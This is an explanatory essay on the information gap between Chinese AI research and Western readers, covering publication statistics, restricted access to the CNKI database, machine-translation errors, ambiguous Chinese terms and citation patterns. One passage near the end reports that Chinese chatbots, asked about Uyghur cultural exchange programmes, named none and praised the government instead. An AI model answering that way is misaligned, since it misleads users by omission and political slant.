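# Following Chinese AI research from the West: information gaps, open-mindedness and international collaboration

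## Where does Chinese AI research appear, and how much of it can outsiders reach?

China and the United States dominate research in artificial intelligence (AI), and scientists in both countries publish much of their best-known work in English. Chinese researchers, companies and officials also write a great deal in Chinese, from doctoral theses to company blog posts. Most AI researchers in China can read English, while few in North America and Europe (here, "the West") can read Chinese. This is one cause of the information gap between what is publicly available about AI research in China and what Western researchers know of it. "Chinese research" here means work from institutions in China, regardless of its authors' nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American research.

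Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter called ChinAI, wrote in an April 2019 article for the technology site TechNode that Chinese outlets translated and analysed any big Western development "within a day or two", whether it was a DeepMind result or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to China's crowded, fast-growing market for technology news. Much less information went from China to the West. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, an interview from about 2021, he said that while researching a report at Oxford he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested, including a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. He started emailing translated chapters to colleagues, and this grew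 into the newsletter. His interviewer, Michael Chui, added that few Western practitioners could keep up with the Chinese-language material even though much of it was open to anyone.

In *Will you learn Chinese to advance in AI?*, the abstract of a 2019 conference talk, Charlotte Han warned that language was turning Chinese AI research into a separate community. She urged the rest of the world to be open-minded about a shift in technological leadership and to offer collaboration, while standing firm on issues such as privacy and autonomous weapons. Her advice sounds sensible, but it assumes that outsiders are missing something important and that they would act better if they knew it, and neither is obviously true.

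Ding relied on a translator's experience rather than measurement, but it is easy to confirm in 2026 that AI research from abroad reaches Chinese readers. Leiphone's *NeurIPS*, a Chinese-language hub that was live in November 2026, collects explanations of papers and talks from the largest machine learning conference. On 2 December, four days before that conference opened, NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 Spans Three Continents for the First Time* (2026) introduced Chinese readers to its invited lectures. His claim about how Chinese research reaches readers abroad is harder to assess, because people blame "the language barrier" for several different problems.

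Some Chinese work is inaccessible to readers abroad, however good their Chinese, because a database has closed or a library has not paid for access. Some is open to everyone but written in a language the reader doesn't know. Other work goes unnoticed. A paper from Zhejiang University can be free to read online in English, yet nobody in Boston thinks to look for it. A Western researcher can also find and read a paper but not believe it because of where it comes from. Translation software doesn't help with a closed database or a sceptical reader, so it matters which problem is present in a given case.

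### How much research there is

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, collected the authors' affiliations from every accepted paper for AI World, a project that maps the field. Citing AI World's analysis, The Wire China reported that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor. For computer science more broadly, the same article reported that the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery published 40,000 articles in 2025, and that 40% had a corresponding author in China, double the 2020 figure.

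NeurIPS has grown again since then, with 7,896 papers in its main track this December, according to Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026). The newest figures by country come from the two other large machine learning conferences, ICLR in April and ICML in July. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) compares ordinary poster papers with the 4% that the organisers chose for oral presentation. NetEase's *ICML 2026 Panorama Report* (2026) presents a count by the research group MTRI, which used eight AI agents to sort 6,341 papers by topic and assigned each paper to its first author's country. The broadest survey is Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers journals as well as conferences and has publication data up to 2024.

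| What the count covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 posters, share of affiliations (AI World) | about 40% | about 30% |
| ICLR 2026 orals, share of affiliations (AI World) | about 30% | about 40% |
| ICML 2026 papers, by first author (NetEase) | 2,446 | 1,675 |
| ICML 2026 "Spotlight" papers, by first author (NetEase) | 154 | 172 |
| AI publications in 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 17.8% | 7.3% |
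| Citations to AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 41 | 46 |

China publishes the most papers everywhere, including at ICML, where it first took the lead in 2026. The United States still leads wherever a committee selects papers for distinction. About one in ten American-led papers at ICML became a Spotlight, compared with roughly one in sixteen Chinese-led papers. We cannot tell from these counts whether the difference reflects quality, taste or how well known the authors are.

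Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts mainland China at nearly 36% of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States and European Union together below 25%. That is twice the AI Index share for China, though both figures draw on the same database, OpenAlex. Much of the difference comes from how the papers are counted. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the 2024 papers but kept them in the total; excluding them raises China's share to about 29%. Hung's source drops papers without a known affiliation, which is about half of them, and splits each remaining paper among its authors' institutions, while Stanford HAI gives every country on a paper full credit. The years and the definition of an AI paper also differ. China comes first in both counts, but its percentage depends on these choices.

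Huxiu's *Has Chinese AI Really Overtaken America?* (2026), a commentary for Chinese readers, pointed out that first-author counts record where the lead author works and cannot represent a country's whole research workforce, let alone its strength in AI. These counts also don't show what people work on. According to an index report that Caixin's *Six in Ten AI Papers Are Cross-Institution Collaborations* (2026) covered in September, research in mainland China is more concentrated on fashionable topics than research anywhere else, while American work is spread more widely.

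CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, citing the AI Index, reports 812 Chinese and 394 American papers on responsible AI at selected conferences in 2025, a subtotal that matters to readers interested in safety. A year earlier, there were 322 Chinese papers and 788 American ones. The exact halving of the American count seems to be at least partly due to a change in which papers the compilers captured, so the size of the shift towards China is less reliable than its direction.

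### Papers in English

Nearly everything in those tallies is in English, and most of the conference work is free to read. Chinese authors post preprints (papers that go online before or without peer review) on arXiv, the free repository used by AI researchers worldwide, and the big conferences put accepted papers on open websites. The AI Index found about 62,500 AI publications in repositories in 2024, roughly as many as the 62,000 at conferences, and another 124,000 in journals. Neither language nor access prevents Western researchers from reading the 2,446 Chinese first-author papers from ICML, so those who don't read them either haven't noticed them or don't believe them.

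Outsiders who read Chinese research in English may still have little chance to meet the researchers. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 Review* reported that Chinese researchers submitted more papers than anyone else to IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, but that visa problems kept many from attending. Scholars at Chinese institutions have also been slower to appear as invited speakers than as authors. China had the most papers at NeurIPS in 2025, but according to the NetEase article, no serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute had by then given an invited talk on the main stage. The article names Liu Tieyan, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, as the first to do so. Before him, Tang Jie of Tsinghua had joined a panel in 2023, and Lidong Zhou had lectured in 2024, but as head of Microsoft's laboratory in Asia.

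### Code, weights and technical reports

Companies often skip conferences and instead publish a technical report, their own paper on how they built and tested a new model. Many Chinese firms also release the model's weights, the trained parameters others need to run it. They post the weights on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and the code on GitHub, its equivalent for software. For major releases, this is among the most open ways to share research.

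In *The Chinese-Western divide in AI*, Blankvoort (2025) drew on his experience compiling a European index of open models. He found that most big Chinese models reach Hugging Face, but others appear only on Chinese platforms, chiefly ModelScope and WiseModel, where following developments requires knowing Chinese. As a result, lesser-known models "often go unnoticed", and new systems sometimes seem to Western observers to come from nowhere. He also noted that much of the work on splitting Chinese characters into the units a language model processes stays inside the Chinese research community.

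The same gap affects statistics on open-source AI. Of AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars (a rough sign of interest from people other than the author), the AI Index places 32% in the United States and 11% in China. The index does not cover Gitee and GitCode, domestic sites that many Chinese programmers use, so the 11% partly reflects where Western analysts look. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the Chinese share is probably too low.

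### Chinese-language journals and theses

The main store of research in Chinese is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database of journal articles, master's and doctoral theses and domestic conference proceedings, with almost all the text in Chinese. It holds more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023).

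The counts in the table are designed to leave out AI research published only in Chinese, so they can't be used to estimate how much of it exists. Stanford HAI restricts its publication figures to English-language work, so a Chinese-language paper is missing from both the Chinese share and the world total. Hung's method loses any paper whose record lacks an institutional address, whatever its language. Measuring the Chinese-only share would require classifying CNKI's holdings with the same definition of AI that the English counts use. It would also require removing duplicates, since a doctoral student may publish results in English first and gather them into a Chinese thesis later. That overlap suggests that outsiders miss a smaller share of the ideas than of the documents. They would most likely find something new in applied work in factories or hospitals, and in theses whose authors never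 published in English.

For a year, foreign users could not reach most of the theses. Even before that, the political scientist Victor Shih complained in South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing* that CNKI withheld "thousands of articles from foreign users". In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began investigating CNKI on the grounds that its database held sensitive information about major projects and core technologies. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* recounts that new rules on sending data abroad took full effect that September. From 1 April 2023, foreign subscribers lost access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the population census. The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) also lists patents among the suspended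 material. Journals stayed open, as CrossAsia, a service for researchers in Germany, told its users at the time.

The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) compared the effect of this and similar closures of business databases to that of the United States blocking foreigners from the journal archive JSTOR and two corporate data services at once. The researchers it interviewed had still managed to keep working.

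Access to CNKI came back in stages, with dissertations in the humanities and social sciences returning before those in science and engineering. In March 2024 the distributor, East View, restored several databases and opened three series of dissertations for testing: literature, history and philosophy; education and social sciences; and economics and management (*Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, 2024). By April, according to East View's updated list, the master's and doctoral databases were open again, along with conference proceedings. The restored items did not include patents. A separate bundle, Academic Reference, still gave only abstracts for dissertations in seven of the ten subject series, including series I, where CNKI files information science.

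Even with access to CNKI restored, some readers still can't reach all of its material. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library, reports that every thesis series is back on the platform, but the university has only series F, G, H and J, which cover the humanities, law and politics, social science and economics. A computer scientist at Berkeley who wants a Chinese thesis on machine learning is therefore limited by the university's subscription rather than by the regulator. That selection makes sense if the main users of CNKI in the West are scholars of China, and it means a good part of the inaccessibility is a purchasing decision. The notice also warned of gaps in the journals because CNKI had removed some articles, even from search, while it reviewed their copyright.

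These notices date from spring 2024. The 2023 closure came with about two weeks' notice or less, so a library that depends on CNKI should not assume its current access will last.

### WeChat, Zhihu and talks

A lot of Chinese technical discussion happens on platforms that look like social media to a Westerner. Laboratories and technology outlets publish long articles through public accounts on the messaging app WeChat. Researchers answer questions on the site Zhihu and argue on Xiaohongshu, a network better known for lifestyle posts. When a dispute over American sanctions broke out at NeurIPS in March 2026, Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the conference's organising committee, gave his view of it on Xiaohongshu, The Wire China reported.

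Most of this is open to anyone with the link, but it is in Chinese, and general search engines cover WeChat poorly, so outsiders have to know which accounts to follow. Some of it also reaches the ordinary web. Huxiu's commentary on first-author counts began as a WeChat post, and NetEase took its ICML figures from a Chinese outlet devoted to AI research. The material found only in these places is mostly background to papers, such as why a team abandoned an approach, what engineers at one company think of another's results, and how laboratories are reacting to a new rule. It also includes recorded talks. None of it appears in citation indexes, but people who follow Chinese AI professionally tend to value it highly.

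### Domestic conferences, and whether the rules favour them

China's professional societies run their own conferences, largely in Chinese and for a Chinese audience. The papers go into CNKI's proceedings database, which foreign users lost access to in 2023 and regained in 2024. If China's system for evaluating researchers led them to publish more of their good work at these conferences or in domestic journals, the information gap would widen whatever anyone in the West did.

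Chinese researchers face some pressure to publish at home. In a February 2020 notice, China's science ministry asked that at least a third of the representative papers in an evaluation should, in principle, come from domestic journals. Quite a few of those journals publish in English, so the rule moves work towards Chinese publishers more than towards the Chinese language. After the 2026 dispute, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, said it would not credit NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists. A former area chair of the conference told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, and that national bodies were asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those events more competitive.

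There is little evidence that researchers have actually moved. Leiphone reports that Chinese submissions to IJCAI did not fall after the China Computer Federation, whose venue rankings matter for careers in China, downgraded the conference. NeurIPS grew by about half between 2025 and 2026. The Chinese share could still have dropped, but growth that large would be unlikely if Chinese authors, the largest group, had withdrawn en masse. For now, an English paper at a famous conference still seems to be worth more to a Chinese researcher than the official signals would suggest.

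### Government documents

Ministries, city governments and state think tanks post plans, draft rules and white papers on their websites, nearly always in Chinese. These documents help readers learn what officials will fund or forbid, and the original is often the only complete version. The Tencent book that led Ding to start translating was a text of this kind, long and publicly available but unread abroad.

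Some Chinese government websites may also be getting harder to reach from abroad. California Insider reported tests in which several ministry websites loaded inside mainland China but refused visitors from foreign internet addresses. The ministries it named handle civil affairs, natural resources and housing, which are marginal to AI, and a single report from a minor outlet is weak evidence of a general policy. A university with partners inside and outside China could easily check the finding.

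### Which country's developers reveal more

Among the companies that build the most capable models, the Chinese ones are in some ways more open than the American ones, in contrast to the picture so far. The AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, training data size or training duration of their most resource-intensive models. The 2025 models labelled on its chart of training data are GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, both from Chinese companies, and Olmo 3, from an American nonprofit. Stanford HAI cautions that it cannot fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese computing power for recent years because the American developers have not reported theirs.

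A researcher in Toronto who wants to know how a leading language model works may learn more from a Chinese technical report, written in English, than from anything San Francisco's AI companies have published. In this part of the field, outsiders face a smaller information gap with Chinese laboratories than with American ones.

The Chinese record is also incomplete. Blankvoort called the openness of China's AI start-ups "rather disappointing" compared with their promises, and suggested that sanctions give companies a motive to hide what hardware they use, particularly if some of the chips were smuggled. Training code is scarce everywhere. The AI Index lists 95 notable models for 2025, and 80 of them came without it. Thirty of the 95 were Chinese, so at least half of the Chinese models came without training code. Weights and a good technical report let an outsider use a model and understand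 its design, but not rebuild it or audit what went into it.

The AI Index comparison uses a snapshot from February 2026. This kind of openness is a commercial choice that a company can reverse with its next release, so the contrast is reliable for 2025 models, but later models need to be checked individually.

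## What gets lost between Chinese and English?

A Western reader can now get a readable English translation of a Chinese white paper within a minute, so language is a smaller obstacle than it was when Ding was emailing translated chapters to colleagues. But translations still contain errors, and even a perfect one doesn't show whether the text is a law, who wrote it, or what the writer was not free to mention.

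### How well machines translate Chinese

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, tested 22 translation systems on 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English passages from twelve fields, including law, science and technology, and academic books and papers. They wanted a harder test because the systems' scores on an older one, FLORES-200, were too close to tell them apart, with all of them between 87 and 95 out of 100 from Chinese to English. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate some 84,000 candidate pairs for specialist knowledge, difficulty and density of technical terms, then kept the hardest in each field. Bilingual annotators checked 600 of the chosen pairs and judged 95% of the reference translations adequate. Another language model graded the systems' translations.

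OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best from Chinese to English, scoring 91.4, compared with 94.9 on the old test. Microsoft Translator dropped from 89.4 to 77.8. Readers of specialist text therefore lose fairly little with a leading chatbot but may lose a lot with a conventional translation service.

Many of the remaining errors are in vocabulary. On average, the systems produced the expected technical term 66% of the time in science and technology, 59% in law and 56% in books and papers. These averages combine both directions and include weak systems. They also make translation look worse than it is, because a good synonym for the reference term counts as a miss. But none of the twelve fields is government policy, and the passages, which average under 200 Chinese characters, are too short to show whether a system keeps a term consistent over forty pages. Li and colleagues work at Tencent and included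 three of its translation models in the test, though none of the three ranked first on this grading.

Automatic grading can miss errors that a patient human would find. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, asked professional translators to examine English-Russian output from WMT, the annual machine translation contest. The professionals spent a median of more than six minutes on each passage and found an average of 4.66 errors, compared with 0.65 for the contest's own annotators, who spent about half a minute. The best systems still seemed to be more accurate than the human translator, though less fluent. If that also held for Chinese, it would help people reading research, who can put up with clumsy prose. But the systems were from 2024, and the result may not apply to another language pair.

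According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in the 2026 contest marked 561,481 errors across 48 translation systems and many language pairs, and graded 49% as major. The data don't include the type of error or a separate figure for Chinese to English. *SiniticMTError* (2025), which covers 2,009 sentences that a single model translated into Mandarin, found many small shifts of meaning rather than complete misreadings. In research or policy, a small shift can change the conclusion.

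### When a weak claim comes out stronger

In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding translated an opinion piece by a professional English-to-Chinese translator. She had been arguing online with someone who believed that growing up bilingual delays speech. Her opponent posted an English abstract that began, "There was limited evidence to suggest" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly than monolingual ones. The opponent read this as saying there was some evidence, though not much, and Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it that way. The translator objected that in academic English the phrase means the evidence is too thin and unreliable to support the conclusion. The Chinese was smooth and each word had a plausible equivalent, so nothing would have alerted a reader to the problem.

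Current models may still get that sentence wrong, but there seems to be no published retest. A similar error occurred in 2026 in a Chinese-to-English translation of an important document. Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a bilingual version of the draft plan that went to China's legislature in March, with the translation done by Anthropic's AI agent Claude Cowork. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, is another English version.

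| Chinese text | Claude's English, in Sinocism | EUCLERA |
|---|---|---|
| 论证建设超大规模智算集群 | "conduct demonstration and construction of ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" | "feasibility studies will be conducted" for building them |
| 居民人均可支配收入年均增长 5.4% | "average annual disposable income for residents growing by 5.4%" | "per capita disposable income increased by an annual average of 5.4%" |
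| 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" | "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| 科技……安全建设 | "safety construction" | "security of science and technology" |
| 两个确立 | "two establishments" | Xi Jinping's core position in the Party and the guiding role of his Thought |

The verb in the top row, *lunzheng* (论证), here means examining the case for something. Chinese planners promised to study whether to build enormous computing clusters, but in Claude's version they are already building them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), also read the passage as exploring the idea. As with "limited evidence", a tentative statement became firmer in fluent prose. Anyone using the AI translation to track China's computing power would record a decision that the government had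 not announced.

The mistake in the income figure is harder to notice. Incomes grew by 5.4% a year, but Claude's sentence could mean 5.4% over the whole period. Claude also left out the opening sentence of Part One, although the Chinese is on the page. Much of the rest follows the original closely. Current systems still make such mistakes, but we can't tell how often from a few in one document.

### Anquan: safety or security

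Some Chinese terms have no single correct English translation. *Anquan* (安全), for example, covers both safety (preventing accidents and unintended harm) and security (protecting against deliberate attack).

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and it appears in the title of the national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its Chinese drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses "safety" instead. The translator explains in a note that the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage.

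A reader who sees "security" will expect rules about hacking, and could easily overlook the standard's requirements on personal data, services for children and discriminatory output. The standard does have some rules about hacking, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors in a model, but they are a small part of it.

"Safety" can mislead a Western AI safety researcher more seriously, because in that field the word often refers to catastrophic failures, such as a system escaping human control. The standard's 31 risks don't include loss of control. They cover violations of "socialist core values" (such as inciting subversion, harming the national image and pornography), discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and other personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000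 test questions, with at least 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content and 20 for each of the other risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which calls these documents "AI security" standards, noted that the final versions still dealt with current harms rather than emerging risks from the most advanced models.

This confusion has affected debate about whether China and the West agree on AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in China and the United States. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville called this an imagined convergence. He pointed out that ten of the signatories had contributed to the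 generative AI standard, which puts the regime's political security first.

Colville is right that the shared word doesn't prove shared concerns, but his evidence doesn't show that the companies were thinking only of censorship. A company can help write rules on political content and also worry about AI systems getting out of control, and in Chinese it would use *anquan* for both. The tests that the signatories run would be better evidence than either translation.

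An English title can also make relevant work hard to find. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) has a passage on public fears about AI that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English-speaking researchers would call this topic "safety", so they could miss the paper when searching for Chinese work on it because the title uses "security" instead.

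Even official names differ between the languages. China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, as given by Carnegie Endowment (2025), translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Development comes first in the Chinese name, and the organisation is a network rather than an association, so it would be a mistake to infer its priorities or structure from the English name.

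### Tongyong rengong zhineng: AGI or general-purpose AI

The five-year plan also calls for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The term can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can, or general-purpose AI, a system that is useful for many tasks.

Xinhua, the state news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but noted that "explore" sounds cautious. On a single page of DigiChina's forum, Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence", while Johanna Costigan argued for "general-purpose" on the grounds that the Chinese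 term describes what the tool is for rather than how human-like it is.

On the discussion site LessWrong, the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* interpreted the term as AGI. It called the plan worrying and suggested that planners who gave AGI half a sentence in 140 pages probably didn't understand what it meant. If the planners meant general-purpose systems, a misunderstanding of AGI isn't needed to explain the brief mention. One person replied with the general-purpose translation, and a commenter there was reluctant to draw a firm conclusion from a machine translation alone.

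The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* relies on the AGI reading to trace the ambition through policy texts back to 2017 and to present AGI as a means of gaining international power. The argument is weaker wherever those texts mean general-purpose AI. But Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has publicly said that he wants to build AGI, so it would also be wrong to conclude that nobody in China is pursuing it.

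Specialists at CSET disagree about whether to translate the Chinese term as "general purpose AI" or "AGI". A translator's note in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* prefers "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable systems rather than ones that resemble human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. Writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Their evidence is broader than a translator's note, but scientists' use of "AGI" in brackets doesn't establish what officials mean when they leave it out.

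The same ambiguity arose in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported the term as "AGI". Heide pointed out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the state-run Economic Daily defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition describes more than a versatile chatbot but doesn't require human-level ability.

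The plan's next sentence contrasts *tongyong* models with industry-specific ones, and there the word plainly means general-purpose. But general-purpose models already exist, so officials who want to explore the way to *tongyong* AI probably have something more advanced in mind. Most likely, they want research into more general systems but have not committed the country to reaching human-level AI. Costigan noted that the government's work report, which sets priorities for a single year, didn't mention AGI.

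### Law, draft or opinion

A reader can understand every sentence of a document and still misjudge its authority. The *China x AI Reference list* (2025), by Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, includes two proposed texts for a Chinese "AI Law", at least one of them available in English. Both are drafts by groups of scholars, not by the government, and China's legislature had not included an AI law in its 2025 plan. A Western analyst could mistake either text for China's forthcoming law.

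A well-connected author's name doesn't show whether a document is official. Zhang Linghan led one of the two proposals, an unofficial suggestion, and is also among the main drafters of the national standard on generative AI.

That standard had three predecessors with almost the same title. The technical committee behind it circulated a draft in October 2023, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The committee issued a finished technical document in February 2024, and CSET noted that it added a security assessment of the hardware supply chain. A draft of the national standard followed in May. The final version, from April 2025, is much more detailed on matters such as personal data and copyright. Someone who finds one of the four through a search engine may quote a requirement that never took effect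 or has since changed.

The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654—2025, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But the standard is meant to support the process of filing models with the internet regulator, and Colville wrote that no company can legally launch a public model in China without filing it and meeting the regulator's standards. "Recommended" is therefore an accurate translation that makes the standard sound weaker than it is. However, CSET doubted that officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly.

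A text's tone is a poor guide to its importance. ChinaTalk described the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI as turgid, but thought it deserved close reading because Xi Jinping rarely speaks directly about the subject. A livelier text may carry less authority. CSET translated an interview with Song-Chun Zhu about the "struggle to control the narrative" of AI. Zhu is a dean at Peking University and a member of China's national political advisory body. His titles sound official, but he was speaking as an interviewee and arguing against the current focus on large language models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reasonably argues that such people are still worth reading, because their ideas can influence policy before any official adopts them.

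English readers also miss Chinese documents because they don't know they exist. China published its guidelines for AI standards in July 2024, and CSET's translation followed in October 2025, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. During those fifteen months, anyone with the link could have machine-translated the guidelines in minutes, but most English readers hadn't noticed them. A routine for checking Chinese sources would help with this, whereas better translation software wouldn't.

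### What writers leave out

Chinese authors write under censorship and official guidance, and whatever they leave out is also missing from the translation. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that official Chinese statements on AGI are more cautious than the American debate. Costigan suggested that policies and slogans show companies that they may discuss AGI but shouldn't make it the country's only approach to AI. A company may therefore leave AGI out of a report because it isn't interested in the topic or because it is being tactful.

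Readers notice an omission only if they have some idea of what should have been there. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work to preserve traditional cultures. Although the answers needed no translation, a user unfamiliar with the subject might have concluded that there were no programmes to recommend.

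## Do Western researchers cite and use Chinese work?

Most Chinese AI papers are free to read in English, so American researchers could easily cite them. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often they did. It covered NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021, well before Chinese open-weight models became popular. It grouped the papers by whether their authors worked in the United States, China or Europe, and examined where the work each group cited came from.

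| Citing papers | Share of citations to Chinese papers | Share of citations to American papers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 21% | 34% |
| American | 9% | 41% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because authors also cite work from Europe and elsewhere.

Chinese papers made up 34% of the dataset but got only 9% of American citations. The 34% is too high a benchmark, because NeurIPS authors also cite older work from other venues, and China published much less of that. It is fairer to compare American authors with Chinese authors, since both groups had roughly the same literature to choose from. For every 100 citations to American papers, Chinese authors made about 62 to Chinese papers and American authors made about 22, a difference of a factor of about 2.8 (21/34 divided by 9/41). Zhao and colleagues published the percentages used in this calculation but did not report the factor themselves.

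The factor doesn't show who is responsible, because it would be just as large if Americans cited both countries' work fairly and Chinese authors favoured their own. It is probably also a little too high. China's share of NeurIPS papers was growing, so the Chinese authors in the sample tended to write later, when there was more Chinese work to cite.

The exclusions are a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues started with 9,460 papers and dropped 4,038 (43%) because AMiner, the Chinese database they used to find authors' employers, had no record of any of the authors. They warn this probably left too many Chinese papers in the sample. They also removed papers with authors in more than one region, and the laboratories of multinational companies such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, whose records rarely showed which office an author worked in. This left 1,792 papers, about one in five.

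Papers with co-authors in both China and the US are especially likely to cite work from both countries, so leaving them out makes the two communities look more separate than they were. A count that leaves out company laboratories also misses some of the most influential AI research in China. Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that, according to an analysis by the journal Nature, the most-cited scientific paper of this century is on deep residual learning, a technique for training very deep neural networks. Its four Chinese authors wrote it at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

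Some of the separation may also come from different interests. Zhao and colleagues mention that tracking people across video footage was an active research area in China, while many North American researchers avoided it because they worried about misuse of biometric data. But they also cite Deep Forests, a general alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University that had no obvious connection to Chinese conditions. It had more than 600 citations, most of them from China. Western researchers may never have noticed it, or they may have looked at it and preferred neural networks.

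Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, found a similar pattern in natural language processing. Researchers in the five countries that published most cited very little work from China, but they also cited very little from Spain, Italy or India, so at least some of the neglect was not specific to China.

### Comparing papers of equal quality

Researchers may cite Chinese papers less because the papers are worse, newer or less relevant. A citation discount is the shortfall that remains after controlling for quality, so measuring it requires comparing Chinese papers with equally good papers from elsewhere. No study seems to do this carefully for AI, but *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) does it for chemistry.

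They began with the 31 most influential chemistry journals and found the scientists who published most in them as last author, a position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory. They kept the 751 who worked outside the United States, 156 of them in China. Then they matched articles from China with articles from other countries that appeared in the same journal and year and had a similar number of authors and a laboratory head at a similar career stage.

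The matched articles also had to have similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, as a stand-in for quality. American citations couldn't be used because they were the outcome being studied. Qiu and colleagues also marked down citations from an author's own country where these were unusually common. They ended up with 6,905 Chinese articles and 9,287 others.

The next step was to identify Americans who could reasonably have cited each article. PubMed, an American database of research literature, ranks articles by how similar their titles, abstracts and keywords are. Qiu and colleagues used it to find later American articles on the same topic, which gave them 188,753 pairs of articles in which one might have cited the other. In simplified form, they estimated:

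*probability of a citation = β₀ + β₁ × China + controls*

Here *China* equals 1 for a Chinese article and 0 for any other. The controls included the article's subfield, the distance between the two laboratories and whether the scientists had worked together before. Of the possible citations, 3.2% happened. The estimate of β₁ was −0.009, meaning that a Chinese article was 0.9 percentage points less likely to get the citation, a drop equal to 28% of the 3.2% average.

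The gap was much larger before any matching. Chinese chemistry articles got 48% fewer American citations than articles from other foreign countries, and controlling for publication year and journal reduced this to 24%. The factor of 2.8 from NeurIPS has no such controls, so a proper comparison would probably shrink it too.

Chemists in China who had trained in the United States faced less than half the discount, although the evidence for this difference was statistically weak. Forty chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China, mostly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, faced no discount. American authors with Chinese names didn't cite Chinese articles significantly less than other foreign articles, but the estimate was slightly negative and too imprecise to rule out a small discount.

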